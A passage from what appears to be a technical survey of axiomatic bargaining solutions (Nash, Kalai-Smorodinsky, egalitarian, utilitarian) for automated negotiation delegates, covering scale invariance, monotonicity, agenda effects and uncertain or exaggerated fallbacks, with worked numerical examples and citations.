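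A scale-invariant rule need not be risk-sensitive. *Risk Sensitivity, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Continuity of Bargaining Solutions* (de Koster, Peters and colleagues, 1983) constructs a rule that is continuous, efficient and scale-invariant but not risk-sensitive. It also proves that adding IIA and individual rationality guarantees risk sensitivity. Suppose instead that side 1's payoff falls when side 2 becomes more risk-averse. Scale invariance lets us rescale side 2's new utility so that it equals the old one at the new deal. Because the new utility is a concave function of the old one, it is at least as high for all smaller gains. The old and new option sets then both contain the old deal, the new deal and the efficient deals between them. By IIA, the rule would have to select both the old and new deals from this common part, but it can select only one.

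The relative utilitarian solution is scale-invariant but violates risk sensitivity. Suppose side 1 has no use for more than €90 of the €100. If both sides' utilities are otherwise linear, the solution gives side 1 €90 and side 2 €10. If side 2's utility is the square root of its share instead, side 2 gets €20.25. Being more risk-averse roughly doubles side 2's share, so a principal cannot tell which side will benefit from a mistake about risk aversion.

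Even under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, greater risk aversion is certain to reduce a side's share only if it applies to every gamble. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that someone who is more cautious about all gambles except those involving breakdown or very bad deals can be the tougher bargainer. Suppose side 1's utility is linear up to €30 and logarithmic above that. She values a coin toss between €40 and €90 at €60, whereas someone with square-root utility values it at €62.50. But she values a toss between nothing and €30 at €15, twice as much as the other person does. Against an opponent with linear utility, she gets 42.6% under Nash and 40.7% under Kalai-Smorodinsky, while the person with square-root utility gets 33.3% and 38.2%. A delegate should therefore ask about gambles that could end without a deal, because questions about gambles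 between reasonably good deals can suggest the wrong adjustment.

The effect of risk aversion can also reverse when the agreement is risky. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers agreements that might leave one side worse off than no deal, such as a fixed-price contract whose costs could overrun. A more risk-averse side then needs better terms before it will sign.

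### Why rankings are not enough

Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, argues that rankings of the deals are not enough for bargaining, because bargainers must decide how badly they want things as well as what they want. A designer might want a rule that uses only each side's ranking, to avoid the problems with units and curvature. But for two sides and a continuous range of deals, Shapley proved that every such rule either lets one side dictate the deal or always selects the fallback.

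Kıbrıs demonstrates this with a split of one unit, in which the payoffs are s and 1 − s. Replacing side 1's payoff with √s and side 2's with 1 − √s preserves each side's ranking of the splits. The new payoffs still add up to one, so the set of possible payoff pairs is unchanged, and the rule must select the same pair. But if the rule depends only on rankings, it must also select the same split. If it originally selected the equal split, with payoffs of (0.5, 0.5), that pair now belongs to the split that gives side 1 a quarter of the unit. Among the efficient splits, the two requirements agree only when s = √s, which means that one side gets everything.

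The result does not apply to a finite list of deals. Fallback bargaining, which appeared among the decoy experiments, uses only rankings and treats both sides alike. *Relative Benefit Equilibrating Bargaining Solution* (Radzvilas, 2017) proposes another ranking-based rule for finite lists, adapted from David Gauthier's method of comparing the sides' relative concessions.

The result does not extend to three people either. The Shapley-Shubik rule, which Kıbrıs describes, starts from the fallback and finds three payoffs that any two people could receive if the third stayed at the previous level. When three people divide 100 units, this gives 50 each, which they cannot all have. Repeating the step from 50 gives 25 each, then 37.5, and the sequence approaches 33.3. Each step depends only on which combinations of outcomes are possible, so changing the spacing of anyone's utilities doesn't change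 the final division.

With two sides, weakening the requirement can lead back to equal gains. Myerson's *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility* (1977) derives equal gains on some pair of utility scales from four conditions, one of which concerns sequences of bargaining problems.

### Whether need should count

A scale-invariant rule cannot take into account how much more a gain matters to one side than to the other. Suppose two people are dividing €100, which one needs for rent and the other would hardly notice. If both have linear utility over this range, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give them €50 each. If the poorer person is more risk-averse because she can't risk leaving with nothing, her need lowers her share below €50.

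Peitler gives an example in which one person values an indivisible object at $100 and another values it at $50. It seems reasonable to give it to the first person, but a scale-invariant rule must treat them as if they valued it equally. But people's willingness to pay also depends on their wealth, so using dollars as the common unit can favour a rich person over a poor one with a greater need.

Rachmilevitch suggests that scale invariance can be a principle of justice, because it prevents one side's share from depending on how intensely the other wants the good. In another interpretation, differences in scale reflect each side's risk of losing its share after the deal for reasons unrelated to the bargaining. If side 2 has a 50% chance of losing whatever it gets, each unit is worth half as much to it. The egalitarian solution would then give side 2 66.7 of the 100 units, so side 1 would get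 less because of a risk it did not cause. A scale-invariant rule would keep the split equal. Whether this is fair seems to depend on the source of the risk, since many people would want to compensate someone for an illness but not for a reckless investment.

Supporters of scale invariance can also reply that comparing needs requires someone to choose a common unit. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) argues that splitting gains equally makes sense only if there is a common currency with equal utility for both players. Some economists have gone further and denied that such comparisons are possible. Narens and Luce (1983) trace this view to arguments like that of the economist William Stanley Jevons, who saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in two minds. *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability* (Ng, 1997) defends such comparisons and criticises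 economists for their bias against them.

Hausman (1995), in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, argues that if well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, the only correct way to compare it between people is to set the top of each person's preferences at 1 and the bottom at 0. He considers this rule unfair and concludes that well-being must be something else. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, disputes that this is the only possible comparison. Even if Hausman is right, his argument does not justify the 0-to-1 scales of automated negotiation, because he means the top and bottom of everything a person could prefer, whereas software uses the best and worst deals on a particular list. On the software's scales, the best available phone contract and the best available medical treatment both score 1, although getting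 the contract is not as good for someone as getting the treatment.

Scale-invariant rules still involve some comparisons. Shapley points out that scaling factors can make an outcome both equitable and efficient, and the Nash solution always has such factors. In the supplier-buyer example, counting each of the buyer's units as two makes the gains at (60, 30) equal and their total as large as possible. This two-to-one exchange rate comes from the available deals, not from any judgment about who needs the contract more.

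The practical case for scale invariance is strong when a delegate faces an unknown counterpart. Under an equal-gains rule, whoever sets the units can obtain almost any split, and a claim of greater need is hard to check. Money is a reasonable common unit when both sides value it similarly, and Nash's solution gives equal money profits when utility is roughly linear in money. If the parties want to take need into account, they can agree on unequal weights in the Nash product. A weight of 2/3 for the poorer person gives her €66.67 of the €100 if both utilities are linear, and later changes of unit do not affect her share.

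## Monotonicity: better options and deals settled in stages

Agreed weights determine how two sides share a fixed set of options, but the set often changes while they talk. A delegate may think of a new contract, or learn that a supplier can deliver sooner than expected. Under the Nash solution, such a discovery can hurt the principal, though one would expect it to help her or at least leave her no worse off. Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed their own rule in response to this objection.

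### The growing option set

In their example, both sides get nothing without a deal. The option set S has corners at (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0). It then grows into a set T with corners at (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0). Whatever positive payoff side 1 demands, side 2 can get more in T than in S. If side 1 demands 0.5, the most side 2 can get rises from 0.83 to 0.85, and if side 1 demands 0.9, it rises from 0.30 to 0.73.

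| Solution | Deal from S | Deal from T |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.75, 0.75) | (1, 0.7) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.769, 0.769) |
| Egalitarian | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.769, 0.769) |
| Relative utilitarian | (0.75, 0.75) | (1, 0.7) |

Side 2 loses 0.05 under the Nash solution even though its prospects have improved. In S, once side 1's payoff passes 0.75, side 2 loses three units for every unit side 1 gains. In T, side 2 loses only 0.3 units for every unit side 1 gains, so whenever side 2's payoff falls by 1%, side 1's rises by more than 1%. The product of the payoffs therefore keeps rising until side 1 reaches its maximum. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the sides equal payoffs in both sets because both have the ideal point (1, 1). In T, equal payoffs require x = 1 − 0.3x, which gives x = 0.769.

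A defender of the Nash solution can reply that it gives side 1 30% more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal does, and side 2 only 9% less. The defender can also reply that two sides who faced T from the start would have no earlier deal on which to base a complaint. This second reply is less convincing for delegates because their lists of options grow during the talks, so S and T can be successive stages of one negotiation.

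### When a new option hurts the principal

Adding one contract worth (1, 0.7) turns S into T, because lotteries between it and (0, 1) supply the other new deals. Suppose only side 2's delegate thinks of this contract. If it expects the Nash deal, it does better to say nothing, because its principal then gets 0.75 instead of 0.7, although side 1 gets 0.25 less. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, both sides gain from disclosure, so the delegate has no reason to hide the contract.

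Only contracts that involve a trade-off carry this risk. If a new contract is at least as good for both sides as the current deal, adding it cannot hurt either side under the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution moves to the new contract. A delegate can therefore safely disclose these contracts, but needs to think harder about ones that would leave its principal worse off than the current deal.

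Most of the rules also limit how much a side can lose when new options appear. The table shows the largest possible loss as a share of that side's gain over the fallback.

| Solution | If the other side's best payoff stays the same | For any new options |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | one third | one half |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | nothing | one half |
| Egalitarian | nothing | nothing |
| Relative utilitarian | almost everything | almost everything |

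When new options are added to a two-sided negotiation, each side keeps at least half of its previous gain under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. This is because both solutions always give each side at least half of its largest possible gain, and new options cannot reduce that largest gain.

Side 2 loses at most one third of its gain when new options leave side 1's best payoff unchanged. Let the gains be (x₁, x₂) in the old Nash deal and (y₁, y₂) in the new one. By the ratio test for imagined deals described earlier, x₁/y₁ + x₂/y₂ is at most 2. Since x₁ is at least half of side 1's largest gain and y₁ is at most that largest gain, x₁/y₁ is at least 1/2. Hence x₂/y₂ is at most 3/2, and side 2 keeps at least two thirds of its gain. For an example where side 2 loses exactly one third, take an option set with corners at (0, 1), (0.5, 1) and (1, 0). The Nash deal is (0.5, 1), and adding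 a contract worth (1, 2/3) moves the deal to that contract.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution guarantees that new options won't hurt a side only if the other side's best possible payoff stays the same. In the earlier split of 100 units, side 2 could receive at most 50. If side 1's delegate points out a way to lift that limit, its own principal's payoff falls from 66.7 to 50.

### Why strong monotonicity is so demanding

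*An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (Roth, 1979) uses restricted monotonicity, a weaker axiom than individual monotonicity that applies only when both sides' best payoffs stay the same. It can still replace individual monotonicity in the Kalai-Smorodinsky theorem, and the Nash solution violates even this weaker axiom in the growing-set example. Strong monotonicity applies to every added option, so under it a delegate could never harm its principal by finding or disclosing a real option.

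No rule can satisfy both strong monotonicity and full efficiency. Suppose side 1 can get up to 80 and side 2 up to 20, and both can get their maximum at once. The only efficient deal is (80, 20). If the limits are reversed, it is (20, 80). Dividing 100 units between the sides allows every deal available in either problem, so a strongly monotonic and efficient rule would have to give each side at least 80, which exceeds the total. The egalitarian solution avoids this contradiction by choosing (20, 20) in both smaller problems, which wastes 60 units in each.

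Adding scale invariance makes even the weaker version of efficiency unattainable for a rule that satisfies symmetry. The split of 100 units with a limit of 50 on side 2 shows why:

- This option set lies inside the split without a limit, where symmetry and efficiency give (50, 50). Under strong monotonicity, side 1 can therefore get at most 50 in the smaller set.
- It also lies inside the set defined by x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 150. Doubling side 2's payoffs makes that set symmetric, so a scale-invariant rule must choose (75, 37.5) there. Side 2 can therefore get at most 37.5 in the smaller set.

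The rule would have to select (50, 37.5) or something worse, although both sides would prefer (55, 45). A designer who wants new options never to hurt anyone must therefore either measure the two sides' payoffs in a common unit, which brings risks of manipulation, or treat the sides unequally.

Kıbrıs points out that a dictatorial rule, which gives one side its best payoff and leaves the other at its fallback, is both scale-invariant and strongly monotone. *Bargaining with nonanonymous disagreement* finds a more appealing exception by letting the fallback depend on who ends the talks. A union might get one payoff if it calls a strike and another if the employer locks the workers out. The difference between these payoffs can serve as a unit because rescaling the union's utilities changes it by the same factor. In this setting, the symmetric Cardinal Egalitarian rule satisfies strong monotonicity,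 scale invariance and the weaker version of efficiency.

### Three or more parties

With three parties, no efficient and symmetric rule satisfies even restricted monotonicity. Roth's proof uses payoffs that can represent a choice between two meeting dates. Monday suits Ben and Cleo, and Tuesday suits Ana and Cleo. A suitable date is worth 1 to a person, and an unsuitable date or no meeting is worth 0. Every efficient lottery over the two dates gives Cleo 1.

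Now Wednesday, which suits Ana and Ben, becomes available. The three positions are interchangeable, so efficiency and symmetry give each person 2/3. Cleo loses a third of her payoff, although nobody's best payoff has changed and every earlier possibility remains. *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* (García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar, 2015) shows that with three or more parties, no fully efficient rule satisfies restricted monotonicity, even without symmetry.

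The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution stays monotone by giving up efficiency. Before Wednesday becomes available, a coin toss between Monday and Tuesday would give Ana and Ben 1/2 each and Cleo 1. The solution requires equal fractions, so it gives all three 1/2 and discards half of Cleo's payoff. If the parties cannot discard payoff, it selects the fallback and everyone gets nothing. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) gives another three-person case in which the solution assigns everyone 1/2 even though a better deal exists.

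*Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) restores efficiency with a rule that continues where the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution stops. The rule makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. It gives (1/2, 1/2, 1) for the original two dates and 2/3 to each person once Wednesday is available, so Cleo again loses, falling from 1 to 2/3. Imai can therefore require individual monotonicity only for certain comparable problems.

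In a group, some members may also make a deal without the rest. Samet and Kalai (1985) study such situations in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* and prove that, given some other weak axioms, only egalitarian solutions are monotonic. A delegate in group talks must therefore choose between rules that may waste payoff and rules under which a new option may hurt its principal.

### Settling a smaller problem first

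One way to stop a new option from hurting either side is to make the existing deal the new fallback. Neither side then has to accept less than it already has. Kalai's axiom for talks in two stages, called step-by-step negotiations, uses the same device. If T contains S, settling S first must lead to the same final deal as negotiating over T at once:

F(T, d) = F(T, F(S, d)).

In the growing-set example, every rule selects (0.75, 0.75) from S. With this deal as the fallback, side 1 can get at most 0.833 in T and side 2 at most 0.775. The deals that both sides accept form a small triangle, and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both choose the midpoint of its efficient edge.

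| Solution | T in one step | S first, then T |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (1, 0.7) | (0.792, 0.763) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (0.769, 0.769) | (0.792, 0.763) |
| Egalitarian | (0.769, 0.769) | (0.769, 0.769) |

Both sides do better than under the deal of (0.75, 0.75), so disclosing the new contract is now safe. But under the Nash solution, side 2 gets 0.763 if its delegate mentions the contract after the sides have settled S, and only 0.7 if it does so before. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, side 1 gains from waiting, but by less. Only the egalitarian solution gives neither delegate a reason to delay.

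Whoever chooses the first stage can gain much more than this. Suppose side 2's delegate proposes starting with a set of standard contracts from T, none of which gives side 1 more than 0.5. The Nash deal at this stage is (0.5, 0.85), which is already efficient in T. Adding the remaining contracts therefore changes nothing, and side 1 ends with half of what it would have got in one step. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives (0.435, 0.870), which is also final. The egalitarian solution starts at (0.5, 0.5), adds equal gains and ends at (0.769, 0.769) as before. A delegate that uses one of the scale-invariant rules should therefore check which contracts a proposed first stage leaves out before it agrees to make the result binding.

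Any rule that respects the fallback and satisfies step-by-step negotiation is also strongly monotonic. Kalai's axiom requires the final deal to match the one-step deal from the larger set, and the final deal must give each side at least as much as the first-stage deal. A symmetric, scale-invariant rule that meets even the weaker version of efficiency therefore cannot satisfy step-by-step negotiation. Kalai's proportional solutions do satisfy it, because they divide gains in a fixed ratio, and adding more gains in that ratio doesn't change it.

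*Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* examines a weaker version of the axiom. Only the utilitarian solution, restricted to deals that both sides prefer to the fallback, satisfies this version together with several classical axioms. One of those classical axioms requires efficiency when both sides can have their best payoffs at once. If the weaker version of efficiency replaces that requirement, the egalitarian solution is the only other rule that satisfies all the axioms. The utilitarian solution violates Kalai's original axiom in the growing-set example, where it selects (1, 0.7) in one step but (0.833, 0.75) in two.

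*Bargaining with an agenda* (O'Neill, Samet and colleagues, 2004) considers what happens when the stages become very small. At every stage, the sides can choose any deal on the issues raised so far, and the previous agreement stands if they can't agree on a new one. The model suits talks in which the possibilities grow over time, such as those between partners who divide each quarter's profit.

In the earlier split of €100 between a risk-averse person with square-root utility and someone with linear utility, the Nash solution gives the risk-averse person €33.33 if they divide the money in one step. If they first divide €50 and then use that deal as the fallback for dividing €100, she gets €39.28. As the stages shrink, her share approaches €50. When they divide one more cent, her utility curve is almost straight over that amount, so her risk aversion hardly affects the split.

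In this limit, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions lead to the same sequence of deals. So does any other rule that meets a continuity condition and agrees with them when the efficient deals lie on a straight line. The sequence does not depend on the curvature of either side's utility, so very gradual bargaining would protect against a delegate's mistakes about risk aversion. But the result does depend on the order in which the issues come up, and O'Neill and colleagues take this order as given.

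### One issue at a time or a package

Whether order matters depends on what happens to an early deal if later talks fail. In Kalai's procedure, the early deal stays in force. *Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions* (Ponsati and Watson, 1997) concentrates on a procedure in which the sides settle the issues one after another but carry out nothing until all are settled. It calls a rule agenda-independent if the rule gives the same outcome under this procedure as when the sides negotiate all the issues at once.

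Their main theorem is that the Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies agenda independence, efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and a mild condition called issue-by-issue monotonicity. This gives IIA a new interpretation. Provisionally settling one issue removes every package with different terms on that issue. If the best package remains, a rule that satisfies IIA will still choose it.

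To see the difference that provisional deals make, suppose the option set for one issue is T, and a second issue is how to split one additional unit that both sides value equally. Each side's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs on the two issues.

| Procedure under the Nash solution | Side 1 | Side 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each issue settled separately and finally | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Both issues in one package | 1.35 | 1.35 |
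| The issue with set T settled provisionally, then the other | 1.35 | 1.35 |

In the last case, the sides can agree on (1, 0.7) for the first issue and then compensate side 2 by giving side 1 only 0.35 of the further unit. If the first deal is final and the second negotiation ignores it, they split that unit equally. Side 1's delegate therefore has a reason to ask for separate, final deals, while side 2's delegate has a reason to ask for a package covering both issues.

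A bargaining rule is super-additive if a package deal never leaves either side worse off than separate deals would. According to *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, super-additivity is the key requirement behind a rule that Perles and Maschler proposed in 1981. Their rule is also efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant, but Kıbrıs reports that it violates both IIA and restricted monotonicity. *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games* (1982) proves that the axioms behind the rule cannot all hold with three parties.

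Ponsati and Watson also consider two further procedures. The only efficient and symmetric rule that gives the same outcome under all four is the utilitarian solution with equal weights. When payoffs add up across issues, maximizing the total on each issue also maximizes the overall total. But under this rule, a delegate can win every issue by exaggerating the scale of its principal's utilities, whatever order the issues are settled in.

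These theorems assume that the delegates know what each issue is worth to both sides. When they don't, packages have another advantage. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) tested it in experiments with 930 participants. Buyers and sellers bargained over three items by exchanging price offers. On average, only half of the items were worth more to the buyer than they cost the seller. Some sessions allowed offers only on single items, while others also allowed offers on bundles.

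The researchers looked at items whose value only slightly exceeded their cost, because theory predicts that private information will often block these trades. When participants knew the total possible gain but not which items it came from, they traded 72% of such items if they could bundle and 54% if they could not (p = 0.023). The whole difference came from negotiations with more than one item worth trading. Participants who did not know the total traded 57%, so learning the total did not help without bundles.

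A bundle can reveal which items to trade without either side disclosing its values. Suppose a buyer values item A at 20 and item B at 15, knows that the total possible gain is 12, and wants half of it. The buyer offers 14 for A, 9 for B or 29 for both, each of which would give the buyer a gain of 6. If the seller's costs are 12 for A and 11 for B, the seller would gain 2 by selling A, lose 2 by selling B and gain 6 by selling both, so the seller chooses the bundle, which is also the efficient trade. To make separate offers for A and B, the buyer would have to guess how the gain of 12 divides between them.

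When there was a lot to gain, participants who knew the total held out longer for their own terms and disagreed more about what was fair, which led to more breakdowns. They also tended to begin with single items and turn to bundles later. Bochet and colleagues advise against settling the easy issues first, because early agreements restrict the packages that the sides can still put together. A delegate that wants to settle them first can reduce this problem by keeping those agreements provisional.

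## Uncertain and exaggerated fallbacks

If the later talks fail, a provisional agreement lapses and each side is left with its fallback. None of the axioms discussed so far prevents a mistake about a fallback from changing the deal. IIA and the monotonicity axioms apply only when the fallback stays fixed, and scale invariance covers a change in the fallback only when all the other payoffs change with it. Individual rationality rules out complete protection against such mistakes, because if side 2 could get 90 elsewhere, the rule must give it at least 90, so the deal has to depend on the fallback.

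### How far a mistake moves the deal

Suppose two sides divide 100 units, side 1's fallback is worth nothing, and the delegate believes that side 2's fallback is worth d₂. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give side 2 d₂ units and split the remaining 100 − d₂ equally, so side 2 gets 50 + d₂/2. If the delegate believes side 2's fallback is worth one unit more, half a unit moves from side 1 to side 2.

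The axioms themselves produce this result. When deals are measured by each side's gain over its fallback, those that both sides would accept form a symmetric triangle. Any efficient and symmetric rule that depends only on these gains must choose the midpoint of the triangle's efficient edge.

The rules behave differently when the option set is less regular. In the supplier-buyer example, suppose the delegate believes the buyer could get 10 without a contract, when the buyer would actually get nothing.

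| Solution | True fallback of 0 | Believed fallback of 10 | Buyer's gain from the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (60, 30) | (50, 35) | 5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (48, 36) | (44.4, 37.8) | 1.8 |
| Egalitarian | (40, 40) | (33.3, 43.3) | 3.3 |
| Relative utilitarian | (80, 20) | (80, 20) | 0 |

The relative utilitarian contract stays the same until the buyer's believed fallback reaches 20. After that, all the efficient contracts that both sides would accept are tied. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, a side never gains more than half a unit for each unit added to its fallback. Under the egalitarian solution, it can gain almost a full unit if a large gain for that side means only a small loss for the other.

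A corner in the option set can keep the Nash deal fixed when a fallback changes. If the corners are (0, 100), (75, 75) and (100, 0), the Nash deal stays at (75, 75) until side 2's fallback exceeds 50. But a fallback of 30 moves the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal to (63, 79) and the egalitarian deal to (52.5, 82.5).

### Why exaggeration pays

*Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (Thomson, 1987) introduced disagreement-point monotonicity, the axiom that improving a side's fallback never leaves that side worse off. This seems fair when the improvement is real, but an invented alternative works just as well if the delegate accepts it as real and still sees room for a deal.

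In the split of 100, if side 2 has no alternative but convinces the delegate that it has an offer worth 60, side 2 gets 80 instead of 50. Checking the deal against the principal's own fallback does not expose the lie, because the principal's 20 is still better than nothing. Side 2 can also mislead the delegate about the principal's fallback. Suppose the principal, side 1, really has an offer worth 40 and side 2 has none. The deal should be (70, 30), but it becomes (50, 50) if side 2 either invents an offer worth 40 or persuades the delegate that side 1's offer will fall through.

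When both sides exaggerate equally, the exaggerations cancel out as long as the claimed fallbacks leave something to share. If each side claims a fallback of 40, the deal remains (50, 50). If each claims 60, the claims total 120, more than the 100 units available, so no deal appears possible and the sides may lose everything.

A stricter version of the axiom requires a side's payoff to rise whenever its fallback does. The Nash solution violates it in the corner example. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (Rachmilevitch, 2010) proves that for two sides, only the egalitarian solution satisfies this version together with efficiency, symmetry, IIA and invariance to the choice of zero on each utility scale.

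To see why, suppose a rule chose (50, 50) when the fallbacks were 0 and 20. We could remove unchosen deals until the option set was symmetric, and by IIA the rule would still choose (50, 50). With this symmetric set, it would also have to choose (50, 50) if both fallbacks were 20. Side 1 would then gain nothing by raising its fallback from 0 to 20, which the strict version forbids. So the rule can give equal payoffs only when the fallbacks are equal, and shifting the zero of one side's scale turns this into a requirement that both sides gain equally. A designer who worries about bluffing has little reason to want the strict version, since it guarantees that a side gets a better deal whenever its exaggeration is believed.

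Real improvements in a fallback can be wasteful too. *Pre-bargaining Investment Implies a Pareto Ranking of Bargaining Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2022) models parties that spend money on lawyers or weapons before they negotiate. In equilibrium they all spend the same amount, so nobody gains an advantage, but the spending shrinks what they have to share. The more a rule responds to fallbacks, the more they waste. Under certain conditions, including a symmetric option set, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution responds less than the Nash solution and so leaves everyone better off. Delegates that collect outside offers only for leverage could create the same kind of waste, and could do it with so little effort that they flood other people with negotiations that lead nowhere.

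### Fallbacks that only one side knows

A delegate might try to reward honest reports of a good fallback without rewarding false ones. Suppose side 2's fallback is worth either 0 or 60, and only side 2 knows which. If claiming 60 always brings a better deal, side 2 will claim 60 whether or not it is true. The delegate can discourage the lie by sometimes ending the talks after a claim of 60. Suppose a claim of 0 leads to (50, 50), and a claim of 60 leads to (20, 80) with probability 5/8 and to no deal otherwise. If side 2's fallback is 0, it expects 50 from either claim and has no reason to lie. But if its fallback is 60 and it says so, the talks fail with probability 3/8, and each failure loses 40 units of joint gain.

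According to *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022), this conflict is hard to avoid. The paper assumes that each side alone knows its fallback and that both know an agreement would be better for them than none. If the efficient deals lie on a straight line and every combination of possible fallbacks could occur, a procedure that always reaches an efficient deal cannot make a side's expected payoff depend on its fallback. This holds even if the fallbacks are correlated. If they are independent, it also holds when the efficient deals lie on a curve.

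The proof for the straight-line case treats the reports as moves in a game. If every pair of reports leads to an efficient deal, the payoffs always add up to the same total, so whatever one side gains by its report, the other loses. Each side can guarantee itself a certain expected payoff, and the two guaranteed payoffs add up to that total. So neither side can expect more than its guaranteed payoff, whatever its fallback, because the other side would then get less than it can guarantee itself.

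A procedure that tries to give both sides equal expected gains whatever their fallbacks does especially badly. Van Damme and Lang show that if the fallbacks are independent and the sides are dividing a fixed surplus, it ends without a deal unless both sides have their lowest possible fallbacks. They also doubt that a threat to break off talks is credible, since both sides would want to reopen them.

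A fixed deal removes the incentive to lie. In the example, (35, 65) is acceptable to side 2 whether its fallback is 0 or 60. If the two fallbacks are equally likely, the 35 that side 1 receives equals its average under the Nash solution with perfect information, which gives it 50 half the time and 20 the other half. A delegate that believed every claim of 60 would get side 1 only 20.

The negotiation manual *Getting to Yes* advises negotiators to improve their best alternative to a deal. Van Damme and Lang conclude that this advice is incomplete, because an alternative that the other side cannot observe may not affect the deal. But their theorem assumes that both sides reason strategically about each other's reports, so an agent that simply believes the other side's reports could still lose out to a bluff.

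### Agreeing before the fallback is known

Sometimes neither side knows the fallback yet. For example, Side 2 might be waiting to hear whether it has won another contract, and the sides can settle now or wait for the news. Thomson and Chun (1990) study this kind of problem, in which the options are known but the fallback is not, in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*.

Suppose the possible deals give sides 1 and 2 payoffs x₁ and x₂, both at least zero, with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 100². The efficient deals form a quarter circle, so the more one side has, the more the other must give up to provide it with another unit. Side 1's fallback is 0, and side 2's will be 0 or 60 with equal probability. If the sides settle early, they use the average fallback, (0, 30).

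| Solution | Deal if the fallback is 0 | Deal if the fallback is 60 | Average from waiting | Early deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (70.7, 70.7) | (34.0, 94.0) | (52.4, 82.4) | (54.1, 84.1) |
| Nash | (70.7, 70.7) | (48.8, 87.3) | (59.8, 79.0) | (61.8, 78.6) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (70.7, 70.7) | (51.5, 85.7) | (61.1, 78.2) | (63.9, 76.9) |

Both sides gain from settling early under the egalitarian solution. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, side 1 wants to settle early and side 2 wants to wait. Side 2's preference depends on how its payoff grows with its fallback. Under the Nash solution, the first 30 units of fallback add 7.9 to its payoff and the next 30 add 8.7, so side 2 does better with an even chance of 0 or 60 than with a certain 30. Under the egalitarian solution, the first 30 units add 13.4 and the next 30 add 9.9, so the certain 30 is better.

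The axiom that separates the rules is disagreement-point concavity. For any two fallbacks d and d′ and any probability p, it requires

F(S, pd + (1 − p)d′) ≥ pF(S, d) + (1 − p)F(S, d′)

for both sides. In words, neither side should prefer to wait.

The egalitarian solution always satisfies this axiom. In the example, each side gains 70.7 over its fallback in one case and 34.0 in the other. Because the option set is convex, the average of the two later deals is also possible, and it gives each side 52.4 more than the average fallback. The largest equal gain from that fallback must therefore be at least 52.4, and here it is 54.1. The argument fails for the Nash solution because the ratio between the two sides' gains changes with the fallback.

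*Individual disagreement point concavity and the bargaining problem* (Bossert and Peters, 2021) uses a weaker form of the axiom to characterise Kalai's proportional solutions. The conflict over timing also disappears under the Nash solution when the efficient deals lie on a straight line. In the split of 100, settling early on a fallback of 30 gives (35, 65), which is also the average result of waiting. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) characterises a family of "linear" solutions that includes both the Nash and the egalitarian solutions.

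Timing can also matter when the options are uncertain. Suppose both fallbacks are 0, and the sides will face one of two situations with equal probability. In one, they divide 100 units. In the other, side 1 can get up to 100 and side 2 up to 20, with no conflict between them. If they wait to see which situation they face, the Nash deals are (50, 50) and (100, 20), an average of (75, 35). If they plan ahead, the Nash solution gives each side an average of 55, with side 1 getting only 10 of the 100 units in the first situation, so side 1 would much rather wait. Under the egalitarian solution, planning ahead raises both sides' average from 35 to 55.

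Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proves that any rule that satisfies efficiency, IIA and a concavity condition for this kind of uncertainty must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. The utilitarian rule also satisfies a stronger condition under which timing makes no difference. Both rules need a common unit of utility, so a designer who wants to avoid disputes about timing must risk disputes about units.

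A cautious side may care more about its worst result than about its average. *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Bossert and Peters, 1999) assumes that the sides know only that the fallback is one of two points. Each side judges a rule by the smaller of its two possible gains. A rule is "maximin efficient" if no other pair of deals, one for each fallback, would raise this smaller gain for everyone. Suppose that in the quarter circle one side will have a fallback of 60 and the other 0, but nobody knows which. Under the Nash solution, the side with the fallback of 60 gains only 27.3 over it, so each side's worst gain is 27.3. Under the egalitarian solution, each side gains 34.0 in both cases.

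Bossert and Peters show that every maximin efficient rule follows a path from the fallback along which neither side's payoff falls, and selects the deal where the path meets the edge of the option set. The path can depend on the option set but must keep the same shape for every fallback. The egalitarian path is a straight line that adds equal amounts to both payoffs. The Nash solution has no such path, because its gains are (48.8, 27.3) from one fallback and (27.3, 48.8) from the other, and any path through both points would have to lower one side's payoff.

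### Settling now, checking, or writing a conditional contract

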